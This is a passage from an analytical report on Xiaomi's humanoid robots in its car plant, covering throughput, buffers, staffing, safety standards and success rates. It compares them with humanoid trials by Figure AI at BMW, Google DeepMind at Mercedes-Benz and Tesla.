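But the station then has to replace the panels the line has taken. According to Gershwin's slides, a line can't produce more on average than its slowest station, even with unlimited buffers. If the robots need the full 76 seconds for a good round, their station averages 44 panels an hour. A line that otherwise ran nonstop at 47 would drain the buffer by more than three panels an hour, so a stock of ten would last about three hours.

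To keep up with such a line, the robots would have to finish a successful round in about 70 seconds, which leaves an average of six seconds per round for stops. With a 98% success rate, 74.8 seconds would be enough.

In practice the robots would need to be somewhat faster still, so that the buffer refills before the next failure. Suppose a good round takes 65 seconds. The station falls 49 seconds behind with each one-minute stop and makes up 11 seconds in each good round, so it needs four or five good rounds to recover. There's more than a one-in-three chance that the robots fail again before then. A standard bound from queueing theory suggests that with four panels in reserve, which is a small buffer for a car plant, the rest of the line would have to wait in fewer than 1% of rounds.

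If stops elsewhere limit the line to an average of 40 cars an hour, the nut robots could keep working during those stops and refill the buffer, even at 76 seconds a round. Their average of 44 panels an hour would be enough, and a large enough buffer would recover almost all of the 2.5 cars an hour lost in the previous example.

If each failure stopped the station for five minutes and a successful round took 65 seconds, the average cycle would be 94 seconds, or 38 panels an hour. No buffer could raise that rate to 40.

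Gershwin's example of a 20-machine line shows how much buffers can raise output under better conditions. Each machine handles one part a minute, fails on average after 200 minutes of work and takes 10.5 minutes to repair. A single machine would make 0.95 parts a minute. The line makes only 0.487 without buffers, but 0.88 with buffer space for 430 parts spread sensibly between the machines.

In the same example, frequent short stops are easier to absorb than rare long ones. The line needs 485 spaces to reach 0.88 if one machine fails twice as often, but 523 if that machine takes twice as long to repair, even though the machine loses the same amount of time in both cases. This slightly favors humanoids that often fumble a nut but recover quickly.

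Buffers take up floor space, tie up money in unfinished parts and need equipment to move the parts in and out. They can also delay the discovery of faults. If a bad nut is found only when somebody fits a bolt, and 40 panels are waiting in between, the March robots will on average have spoiled another four. If the cause is a slipped fixture, all 40 may be bad.

### How many stations could one attendant cover?

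The March robots would need help about 4.6 times an hour. If an attendant takes 30 seconds to walk to the station and 60 seconds to clear each failure, this would take up nearly 12% of the attendant's time. One person could in theory cover eight such stations, but two or three of them would often be waiting for help at once.

A more sensible plan leaves the attendant free about two thirds of the time. If failures at different stations are independent, a station that needs help then waits about another 20 seconds on average before the attendant can set off.

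| Success rate | Calls per hour from each station | Share of attendant's time | Stations per attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 4.6 | 12% | 3 |
| 98% | 0.9 | 2.4% | 14 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 1.2% | 28 |

Fourteen or 28 stations may be too far apart for a 30-second walk, so the last two figures are upper limits. The earlier throughput example also looks optimistic, because with the walk and the wait each stop lasts about 110 seconds instead of 60. At that length, a line without buffers would make about 41 cars an hour.

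The March robots would save little labor. With one nut on each side, two humanoids would take over about a quarter of one worker's time, but their failures would take up 12% of an attendant's time. The net saving would be about an eighth of one person's working time, before counting the people who maintain and charge the robots. With four nuts on each side, the worker would be busy 57% of the time, and the robots would save almost half a job. At a 98% success rate, the attendant would spend very little time on failures, so the robots would save nearly all the time the worker would spend on the task.

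A count of how often operators stepped in during the March trial would replace most of the assumptions in this estimate.

### Can a person reach in while the robots keep working?

A worker probably couldn't reach into the fixture to correct a failure while the station kept running, at least as Xiaomi has described it. The pin is within reach of the robots' hands, and the slide table and tightening tool could also injure someone. Even if the humanoids were harmless, the table and tool would have to stop before anybody put a hand on the fixture. Because a panel needs nuts on both sides, stopping one robot soon leaves the other with nothing to do.

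Ordinary industrial robots usually work behind a fence, and a switch stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Plants also have robots that work next to people. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, calls an application collaborative if the person and the robot share the same safeguarded space for at least part of the job. A worker reseating a nut next to a working humanoid would meet that definition.

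Humanoids are harder to stop safely than fixed arms. Cutting the power normally makes a fixed arm safe, but, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains, it may make a two-legged robot fall over, which could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The article's example is a 150-pound (68 kg) robot, almost exactly the weight of Xiaomi's humanoid. A robot that heavy could fall on an attendant bending over the fixture.

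The robot could instead pull back its arms and keep balancing with its motors on. The attendant's safety would then depend on the balance software and on the robot not starting to move again. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained at a trade show that the industry lacked even a basic emergency stop, "that easy big red button", according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*.

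Safety standards for such machines are still being written. The humanoid study group of the engineering association IEEE (2025) called stability the critical bottleneck, the area that most urgently needed performance measures and safety tests. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). The draft covers the robots themselves, and a second part is to cover how to integrate them into a workplace such as the nut-loading station.

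A second fixture could avoid much of the problem. The slide table could move a fixture with a badly seated nut to a protected spot outside the robots' reach, where the attendant would reseat the nut while the robots loaded the other fixture. The line would then lose only the time needed to swap fixtures. If each swap took five seconds, even the March robots' failures would reduce output by less than 1%. The plant would have to pay for the extra fixture, guarding and floor space, and would still need someone to come to the station every 13 minutes.

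## Did Xiaomi's later results close the gap with human workers?

Xiaomi's robots closed most of the reliability gap with human workers at the nut-loading station in four months. On 14 July 2026, the company reported a both-sides success rate of 98%, up from 90.2% in March. This means failures fell from about one round in 10 to one in 50. Manual work at the station fails in about 1% of rounds, so the robots still failed roughly twice as often as people.

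Xiaomi reported that its robot trailed human workers by one percentage point. The two may have been level if the company's 99% figure for manual work covers only one side of the station, but Xiaomi would very likely have announced a tie if there had been one.

### How much weight can the 98% bear?

Xiaomi published less about the July result than about the March one. In March it gave the length of the run and the pace of the line, but 辛's detailed account of the July update includes neither. Christa writes that it is also unclear how many rounds there were, what counted as an error, and whether there was any rework or human help. Parolari's headline combines 76-second cycles with a 98% result, but the first number comes from March and the second from July, and Xiaomi hasn't shown that the robots achieved both in the same run.

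The improvement is probably real even if the July test was as short as the March one. In 143 rounds, a 98% success rate would mean 3 failures instead of 14, and luck alone would produce a difference that large about once in a hundred tests.

The comparison with people is much less certain. With 3 failures in 143 rounds, the 95% confidence interval for the robots' success rate runs from about 94% to 99.3%, so they could be slightly better than the workers or fail six times as often. Xiaomi would need roughly 1,000 rounds, or 21 hours at the line's fastest pace, to have a good chance of distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 99% one. It may well have collected that much data in four months, but it hasn't said so.

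eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026) objects that a production line can't afford a robot that occasionally gets the job wrong. Taken literally, that would rule out the human workers too. Still, at 98% the robots have only an even chance of completing 34 rounds in a row, about 43 minutes of work, compared with 69 rounds for people.

### What changed between March and July

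According to 辛, Xiaomi's engineers gave the robots what they call an active compliance strategy. When a part won't go in, the robot senses the resistance, shifts its hand slightly and tries again. 辛 describes this for plastic panels at another station, so it is only a guess that it also helped with the nuts. The strategy would suit nuts well, because one that catches on its pin may need only a small turn.

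If four out of five retries worked, they could account for the whole improvement, even if first attempts were no more accurate than before. But each retry takes time, so the missing cycle time is a serious omission. The robot could now seat nearly every nut and still be too slow in one round out of ten because that round took more than 76 seconds.

Xiaomi also connected the robots to the factory's software. A robot that sorts panels now receives the panel and slot numbers directly, without having to read a paper list. This removes a source of mistakes in sorting, where the wrong panel is an error even if the robot places it correctly. The software connection can hardly explain the progress with the nuts, because a robot that places the same nut every time has no part number to look up.

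Practice may have mattered more than either change. The robots are trained to improve through repeated attempts, and they would have made many during four months in the plant. Xiaomi hasn't published a comparison that separates these causes.

### Two new jobs at 90%

The July update also covered two new jobs, each with a success rate of 90%. In the first, a robot sorts side panels for the centre console, the unit between the front seats. It takes the required panel out of a box and slides it into a numbered slot in a wheeled rack. Presumably the rack holds the panels in the order the cars will need them.

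These panels are long, soft plastic parts that bend and slip in the hand. A small error in the grip grows along the length of the part. If a panel were 60 centimetres long, a two-degree tilt at one end would move the other end by about two centimetres, enough to miss a narrow slot. According to 辛, the robot adjusts the panel in its fingers before inserting it. When it leans forward to reach a distant panel, it rests a hand on the edge of the box for balance.

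The second job is folding empty parts boxes so the plant can send them back. One robot sets a box in front of a second robot, which folds it, and the factory software coordinates the two robots.

The 90% success rate for panels looks similar to the March result for nuts, but Xiaomi hasn't said whether it counted single panels, whole racks or something else. It gave no human success rate for either job. If each car needs two side panels and the 90% applies to each panel, the robots would fail about 76 times in an eight-hour shift at the line's fastest pace. Some failures would be easy to fix, such as a panel that falls back into the box. A panel in the wrong slot could be worse, because a worker further down the line might fit it to the wrong car.

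Xiaomi hasn't said how much new training each job required, so 辛 goes too far in taking the new jobs as proof that the robots' skills transfer from one station to another. A robot that had learned every job from scratch would look the same in a video.

The new jobs do show that the robots could handle more than one kind of part, which was still a plan in March. But these jobs are still a tiny part of the work people do in the plant. To train its new robot hand, Xiaomi collected data on 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 typical sections of final assembly, according to 凤凰网科技. A new employee might need a few days to learn one of these jobs, but could then move to another without an engineering team's help.

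### Did a better AI model make the difference?

Xiaomi released a new vision-language-action model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in the same month as the 98% result, but there is no published evidence that the model ran the nut-loading robots.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes training a model on more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation. People made the recordings by doing tasks with handheld grippers while cameras filmed them. This requires no robot, so it is much easier to do on a large scale than recording a robot under remote control. Another AI model then labelled each short clip with a description of how the scene changed, finishing the whole collection in about two weeks. In a second stage, Xiaomi's model learned to control real robots and follow ordinary instructions by training on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot recordings.

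The paper gives little support for Christa's view that the release is a sign of how much Xiaomi feeds data from its own production back into its robots. The handheld recordings come from homes, businesses, offices, outdoor spaces and industrial sites, and Xiaomi made its own robot recordings in household settings.

The tests on real robots also had little to do with cars. Xiaomi's researchers gave the model four tasks that were new to it: packing a phone, loading a washing machine, refilling a printer and packing a box. With less than 10 hours of recordings per task on average, the model succeeded in 75% of trials. A rival model, π0.5, reached 40% with the same data. The older Xiaomi-Robotics-0 never completed the laundry task under these conditions.

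The 75% is a rough figure because each task had only ten trials, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The tasks were also longer and more varied than placing a nut, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model could match the 98% in the plant. The model's more relevant strength is that it needs less new data. Xiaomi had recorded more than 300 hours per task for the Lego and towel tests with Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a plant that wants to move robots between jobs would benefit greatly from a reduction close to that.

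The precise-movement tasks in RoboDojo, a set of simulated robot tasks, are closer in difficulty to the nut task. The newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded 18.8% of the time, about four times the 4.6% rate of the older Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but it still failed more than 80% of these tasks.

In its own announcements, Xiaomi discusses the model separately from the factory. In November the company described Xiaomi-Robotics-1 as the basis of a trial in an apartment building for its staff, according to 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). A wheeled robot tidied three rooms there in just over half an hour. The model had 100,000 hours of general training, but engineers still collected several hundred more hours of data for that trial, some of it by steering the robot remotely in the building.

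Xiaomi may have tried early versions of the model in the car plant before releasing it. But in August, eWeek named Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as an example of the models behind the factory robots. More practice with the existing system is the simpler explanation for the July result.

### A new robot in August

The robot's body may have changed as well. On 19 August, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, Xiaomi presented a new humanoid with a light-grey body and a silver, helmet-shaped head. eWeek calls it Tieda. At the show it picked up bouquets, added scented sheets and handed them to visitors. Xiaomi said that an AI model controlled these movements rather than a fixed script.

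According to eWeek, the robot had trained in the car plant for roughly four months. If that period ended in August, the robot would have started in April, after the three-hour run. The March and July results would then have come from different machines, and better hardware could explain some of the improvement. But eWeek also credits the new robot with the March result, so the four months may be the time between Xiaomi's two announcements.

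In August, Xiaomi's robotics business still had no outside revenue and was building prototypes for internal use, so it had no customers who could report how the robots performed in their plants.

### The eight-hour run in November

On 3 November Xiaomi announced that its robots had completed their first eight-hour run in the car plant. Two humanoids sorted console panels in the general assembly workshop and met the station's needs for the full day, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026). Long Văn's *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (2026) identifies them as CyberOne 02 robots, citing Chinese media.

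In the most detailed account, on 凤凰网科技, self-driving carts brought panels to the two humanoids and took full racks away. When a panel jammed, the robot pulled it back a little, lined it up again and pushed it in. A smaller wheeled robot collected parts the humanoids dropped. When one humanoid ran low on battery, it left for the charger on its own and the other covered the station. A safety attendant stood nearby for the whole run and reportedly never had to step in.

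That is clear progress from March, when Xiaomi said nothing about interventions. But the plant still had to pay the attendant, so the run wouldn't have saved a full job even if the robots had done everything a worker normally does.

Xiaomi published no success rate or panel count. 中财网's *小米机器人首次挑战8小时稳定作业 机器人应用加速落地* (2026) and Gasgoo both repeat Lei Jun's claim that the robots met the day's demand, but neither gives a figure to support it. The robots still made mistakes, including dropped and jammed panels. They could have failed on one panel in ten, as in July, and still finished without human help if they and the wheeled robot corrected every failure.

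Xiaomi's claim that the robots met demand is hard to judge without knowing what the demand was. The Chinese reports mention both a full day's work and a full shift's work, and the plant has run two shifts a day since 2024. With two panels per car, an eight-hour shift at the line's fastest pace would need about 760 panels, giving each robot 76 seconds per panel, less the time for charging. If the robots handled the panels for a 1,000-car day in the same eight hours, each would have had 29 seconds per panel. The claim fits either case, or a much easier one if orders were low that day.

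The run also left doubts about how independently the robots worked. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) questions how much real autonomy the video shows, and Maxam also writes of lingering questions. Xiaomi sped up its long video 10 to 100 times. At the highest speed, a person who stepped in for 30 seconds would be visible for only 0.3 seconds.

An uncut video at normal speed would show whether anyone touched the robots, but it couldn't rule out an operator controlling them from another room. Xiaomi says the robots corrected problems by themselves, and there is no evidence of remote control. A log of every intervention, checked by someone outside the company, would be more convincing than any video.

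### Why eight hours of panels isn't eight hours of nuts

Xiaomi has now reported a 76-second pace, a 98% success rate and an eight-hour run, but never all three together.

| Job | Success rate | Length of run | Pace | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts, March | 90.2% | 3 hours | 76 seconds per round | Not published |
| Nuts, July | 98% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Panels, July | 90% | 15-minute video | Not published | Not published |
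| Boxes, July | 90% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Panels, November | Not published | 8 hours, with charging | "Met the day's demand" | Reportedly none |

The timing at the panel station is probably looser. At the nut station, a slow round causes a direct delay because the tightening tool can't start until the nut is on its pin. Panels go into a rack, which acts as a buffer. If a rack held 40 panels (an invented number) and each car needed two, the robots would have about 25 minutes to fill it at the line's fastest pace. They could spend a minute on one jammed panel and make up the time before the rack had to leave.

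The station also kept going while one of its two robots was away charging, so it had either spare time or panels in reserve. This would be harder at the nut-loading station, where the remaining robot would have to do both sides within the same 76 seconds or a third robot would have to fill in.

The long run suggests that the robots' motors, joints and software can last through a shift, which would help at any station. It doesn't show how often the robots would misplace a nut in the seventh hour.

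Xiaomi doesn't appear to have published a newer success rate for the nuts, since 凤凰网科技 was still citing July's 98% in November. Another fivefold drop in failures over those four months would have brought the rate to about 99.6%, better than manual work. That pace was unlikely to continue, because engineers usually fix the most common failures first and the rare ones take longer to find. The team may also have moved on from the nuts to the panels.

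## How does the trial compare with other humanoid factory trials?

Xiaomi's March trial was far shorter than Figure AI's at BMW, the best-known humanoid trial at another car maker, and its success rate was below the 96% that Google DeepMind has since reported from Mercedes-Benz. But only Xiaomi published a success rate, a duration and a line pace together. Figure AI and BMW didn't publish a success rate, and Google DeepMind didn't report how long its robot worked or how fast.

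### Figure's robots load sheet metal at BMW

The closest match to the nut-loading station is a job that the American robot maker Figure AI took on in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 humanoids picked sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. People normally load this fixture. As with the nuts, the next machine can't start until every part is in place, so a slow robot delays production.

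Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the job's requirements. A complete cycle could take up to 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load the parts after the fixture's door opened. The robot had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds. All three parts had to be correctly in place in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and nobody should have to pause or reset a robot.

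The accuracy and intervention figures are targets, and the 84 seconds is a requirement. Figure AI didn't publish what its robots achieved on any of the three. People evidently had to step in sometimes, since the post includes the phrase "every intervention logged".

The targets are also hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per cycle has nearly 430 cycles, so robots that were right 99% of the time would misplace a part about four times per shift. To get through the shift without a reset, the robots would have to correct those mistakes themselves, or a worker could straighten the part without pausing the robot. Figure AI's definition apparently wouldn't count the worker's help as an intervention.

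The post gives totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 X3 SUVs. That is three parts, or one cycle, per car. At 84 seconds per cycle, 30,000 cars would take 700 hours. Over 1,250 hours, the average was one car every 150 seconds, or 24 an hour, compared with about 43 an hour at the 84-second pace.

Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part, but Figure AI's total hours probably count only one working robot at a time. Ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday add up to 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, which fits Figure AI's account of six months of daily running. If the total instead combined the hours of two robots sharing the station, the average would be 75 seconds per car, which would beat the requirement.

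Even so, the slow average doesn't prove that the robots missed the 84-second target. The running time may include tests and line stoppages, and Spartanburg builds several models, so the robots may often have been waiting for an X3.

Figure AI has enough data to state its success rate far more precisely than Xiaomi could after three hours. If Figure's robots succeeded 99% of the time, a sample of 30,000 cycles would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, compared with around five for Xiaomi's March result. BMW kept Figure's robots on the job for months, which suggests that they failed much less often than Xiaomi's or that somebody was always close by to help. At Xiaomi's 9.8% failure rate, they would have misloaded the fixture about 24 times per shift, even at their slow average pace.

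The long run also showed that the forearm, which packs electronics and three joints into a small space, failed more often than any other part. Figure AI redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. A three-hour trial would probably not expose this kind of fault. The BMW robots also had to walk, while Xiaomi's stayed at their workstations. Figure AI estimates that its robots took 1.2 million steps and covered over 200 miles (320 km), or 40 steps and about 11 metres per car.

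BMW Group confirms the ten-hour shifts and the 30,000 cars, though it gives the period as ten months rather than Figure AI's 11. BMW also says the pilot showed that such robots can deliver "measurable added value", but doesn't say how much. Its later decisions are probably better evidence. BMW continued working with Figure AI and announced a humanoid pilot in Germany, in battery assembly and component manufacturing. It would hardly have done this if its production had suffered badly, although it may be paying mainly to learn about the technology.

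### From loading a machine to sorting parts

BMW's next job for Figure AI at Spartanburg was quite different. In June, Weber (2026) reported in *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW’s U.S. Assembly Plant* that the newer Figure 03 robots would do sequencing, which means arranging parts in the order the cars on the line will need them. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot sorts them into a trolley, according to BMW Group. A small train or a transport robot then takes the trolley to the assembly workers.

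Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes a robot that picks up thin-walled parts, puts each in its slot and pulls a heavy metal cart. The post gives no success rate, speed, running time or number of interventions, so readers cannot check its claim that AI can "master" such work.

It is also unclear how far the work had progressed. Figure AI calls it a first demonstration, while Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes it as a test. The Robot Report quotes a BMW manager who was still "looking forward to deploying" the robots.

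Figure AI argues that fixed automation can't do this job, partly because carts, bins and parts never arrive in exactly the same position. That reason is weak, since ordinary robot arms with cameras have picked jumbled parts from bins for years. The need to move a heavy cart between picks is a better reason to use a walking robot, although a wheeled one might do as well.

Xiaomi made a similar change when it moved from nuts to sorting console panels. Sequencing is attractive for such trials because plants have a lot of it, and the parts vary too much for a simple machine. Delays also matter less, because the trolley acts as a buffer, as the rack does at Xiaomi's panel station. A robot could therefore be good at sequencing and still be too slow to load a machine.

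### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported the highest success rate of these trials, 96%. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind ran the test, in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

The robot was an Apollo 2, made by the American company Apptronik. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the tests took place at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot moved loose metal brackets from a bin into a container in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model like Xiaomi's, controlled the arms and hands.

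Google DeepMind called the project a proof of concept. It gave no duration, number of attempts or takt time, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how much luck affected the result. One failure in 23 attempts would round to a 96% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to nearly 100%. Forty failures in 1,000 attempts would also give 96%, but with an interval from about 95% to 97%. With only 23 attempts, the result would be compatible with a robot no more reliable than Xiaomi's pair in March.

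The 96% could also refer to either single brackets or full containers. If a container held ten brackets (an invented number) and the robot placed 96% of brackets correctly, it would fill only about two thirds of the containers without a mistake. If it instead filled 96% of containers without a mistake, its success rate per bracket would be about 99.6%.

According to 凤凰网科技, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the company's model considerably, and that its performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes line. Xiaomi hasn't reported how such a move affected its own model. Cardenas's account is encouraging because such models often perform worse in new surroundings, but he didn't say how large the drop was, and he has a commercial interest in reporting good results.

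Readers in China soon asked about the 4% of attempts that failed, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) quotes one who argued that these failures are what matter on an assembly line. At Xiaomi's fastest pace, a 4% failure rate would mean a failure about every 32 minutes. That would be a nuisance at the nut-loading station but probably tolerable for brackets, as long as the robot detects the mistake before the container leaves.

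### Tesla's missing figures

Like Xiaomi, Tesla builds both cars and a humanoid robot, Optimus, so it can test the robot in its own plants. But on Tesla's earnings call in January 2026, about a month before Xiaomi's announcement, Elon Musk told investors that the company wasn't yet using Optimus in its factories to any material extent. The robots had done some basic tasks there, mainly to learn.

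Musk has usually been optimistic about Optimus, which makes the admission fairly credible. It gives context for Xiaomi's three hours, because at the start of 2026 even Tesla, with its large car plants and expensive humanoid program, couldn't point to much useful factory work. Tesla gave no success rate or speed, so the admission doesn't show that Optimus was worse than Xiaomi's robots at any particular job.

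The published success rates probably give too favorable a picture of the field, because a company whose robots fail half the time has little reason to announce it. Xiaomi's 90.2% is lower than the 96% from Mercedes-Benz, but it could still be high compared with the unpublished results of other trials.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table shows how little the published figures overlap.

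| | Xiaomi, March | Figure 02 at BMW | Figure 03 at BMW | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Place splined nuts on pins | Load three metal parts for welding | Sort parts into a trolley | Sort brackets into a container |
| Tolerance | Not published | 5 mm | Not published | Not published |
| Tied to the line's pace? | Yes, 76 seconds | Yes, 84 seconds required | Not published | Not published |
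| Duration | 3 hours | Over 1,250 hours | Not published | Not published |
| Success rate | 90.2% | Target above 99%, result not published | Not published | 96% |
| Interventions | Not published | Target of zero, result not published | Not published | Not published |
| Source of the figures | Xiaomi | Figure AI, partly confirmed by BMW | None given | Google DeepMind |

Only two of the four trials have a success rate, and their jobs are hard in different ways. Brackets are probably harder to pick up than Xiaomi's nuts, because they lie loose in a bin and can hook into each other, while a feeder supplies the nuts. Brackets should be much easier to put down, since they can land a centimetre off and at an odd angle and still be in the right compartment, but a splined nut has no such leeway.

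The tolerance at BMW probably lies between the two. A 5-millimetre error is small for a large piece of sheet metal but would be far too large for a nut that has to fit closely over a pin.

In Google DeepMind's own results, the success rate depended strongly on the job. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for an earlier model on an Apollo robot. With the same type of hand, the robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing a bulb in is harder because the robot must first line up the threads, and placing a splined nut requires similar alignment.

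The newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 has similarly uneven results. According to 智东西, it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The range of 41 percentage points across these tasks is about seven times the gap between Xiaomi's 90.2% and the 96% at Mercedes-Benz.

The companies also count success differently. Xiaomi required correct nuts on both sides, which implies a success rate of about 95% per side if the sides failed independently. Figure AI required three correct parts, so by the same calculation its 99% target means about 99.7% per part. If Google DeepMind counted single brackets, its 96% is almost the same as Xiaomi's estimated rate per side, and its apparent six-point lead over Xiaomi could come entirely from what each company counted.

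Retries could distort the comparison further. A robot that drops a bracket back into the bin can pick up another, and Google DeepMind may have counted that as a success. Xiaomi hasn't explained how it counted retries either.

### How Xiaomi's result looks beside the others

Xiaomi made the strongest claim about pace. Its robots reportedly met a 76-second takt time, while Figure AI gave an 84-second requirement without saying whether its robots met it. This doesn't show that Xiaomi's robots are faster, because the tasks differed. Xiaomi's robots stood still and handled small nuts, while Figure's robots at BMW walked between racks and a fixture to move three pieces of sheet metal. Google DeepMind reported that its new model was 20% to 30% faster than the previous one, but that doesn't show how either would perform on a moving line.

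Figure AI gave a more detailed breakdown of its cycle time than Xiaomi did. Its robot had at most 37 seconds of each cycle for loading, while the fixture was open. Xiaomi published only its 76-second cycle time. None of the companies published how long a trained worker takes to do the same job, so none of the trials shows that a humanoid works at human speed.

Figure AI's 99% target is the most useful comparison for reliability, because both companies counted a round as a success only if every part was in place. A robot that just met the target would fail in one round out of 100, about a tenth as often as Xiaomi's robots in March. The target also matches the success rate of manual work at Xiaomi's station, and Xiaomi's July result came close to it. It is unknown whether Figure AI's robots did any better than Xiaomi's.

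The BMW trial is much stronger evidence of endurance. It ran about 400 times as long as Xiaomi's three-hour trial, long enough for parts to wear out and for BMW to see how the robots performed on ordinary working days. Xiaomi's eight-hour run in November narrowed this gap only slightly.

Xiaomi was the most open about results, publishing an unflattering success rate and describing typical failures. Figure AI disclosed the most about requirements, defining its measures and stating a tolerance. It also named the part of the robot that broke most often. A plant manager deciding whether to buy such a robot would need both kinds of information, along with a count of interventions, which neither company provided.

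All these trials have little outside confirmation, and Xiaomi's has the least. BMW confirmed some of Figure AI's totals and could have contradicted the others. Mercedes-Benz could likewise have contradicted Google DeepMind's 96% figure, although Mercedes-Benz and Google have both invested in Apptronik and would benefit from good news about its robots. Xiaomi built the robots, owns the plant and counted the nuts, so no other company could have contradicted its results.
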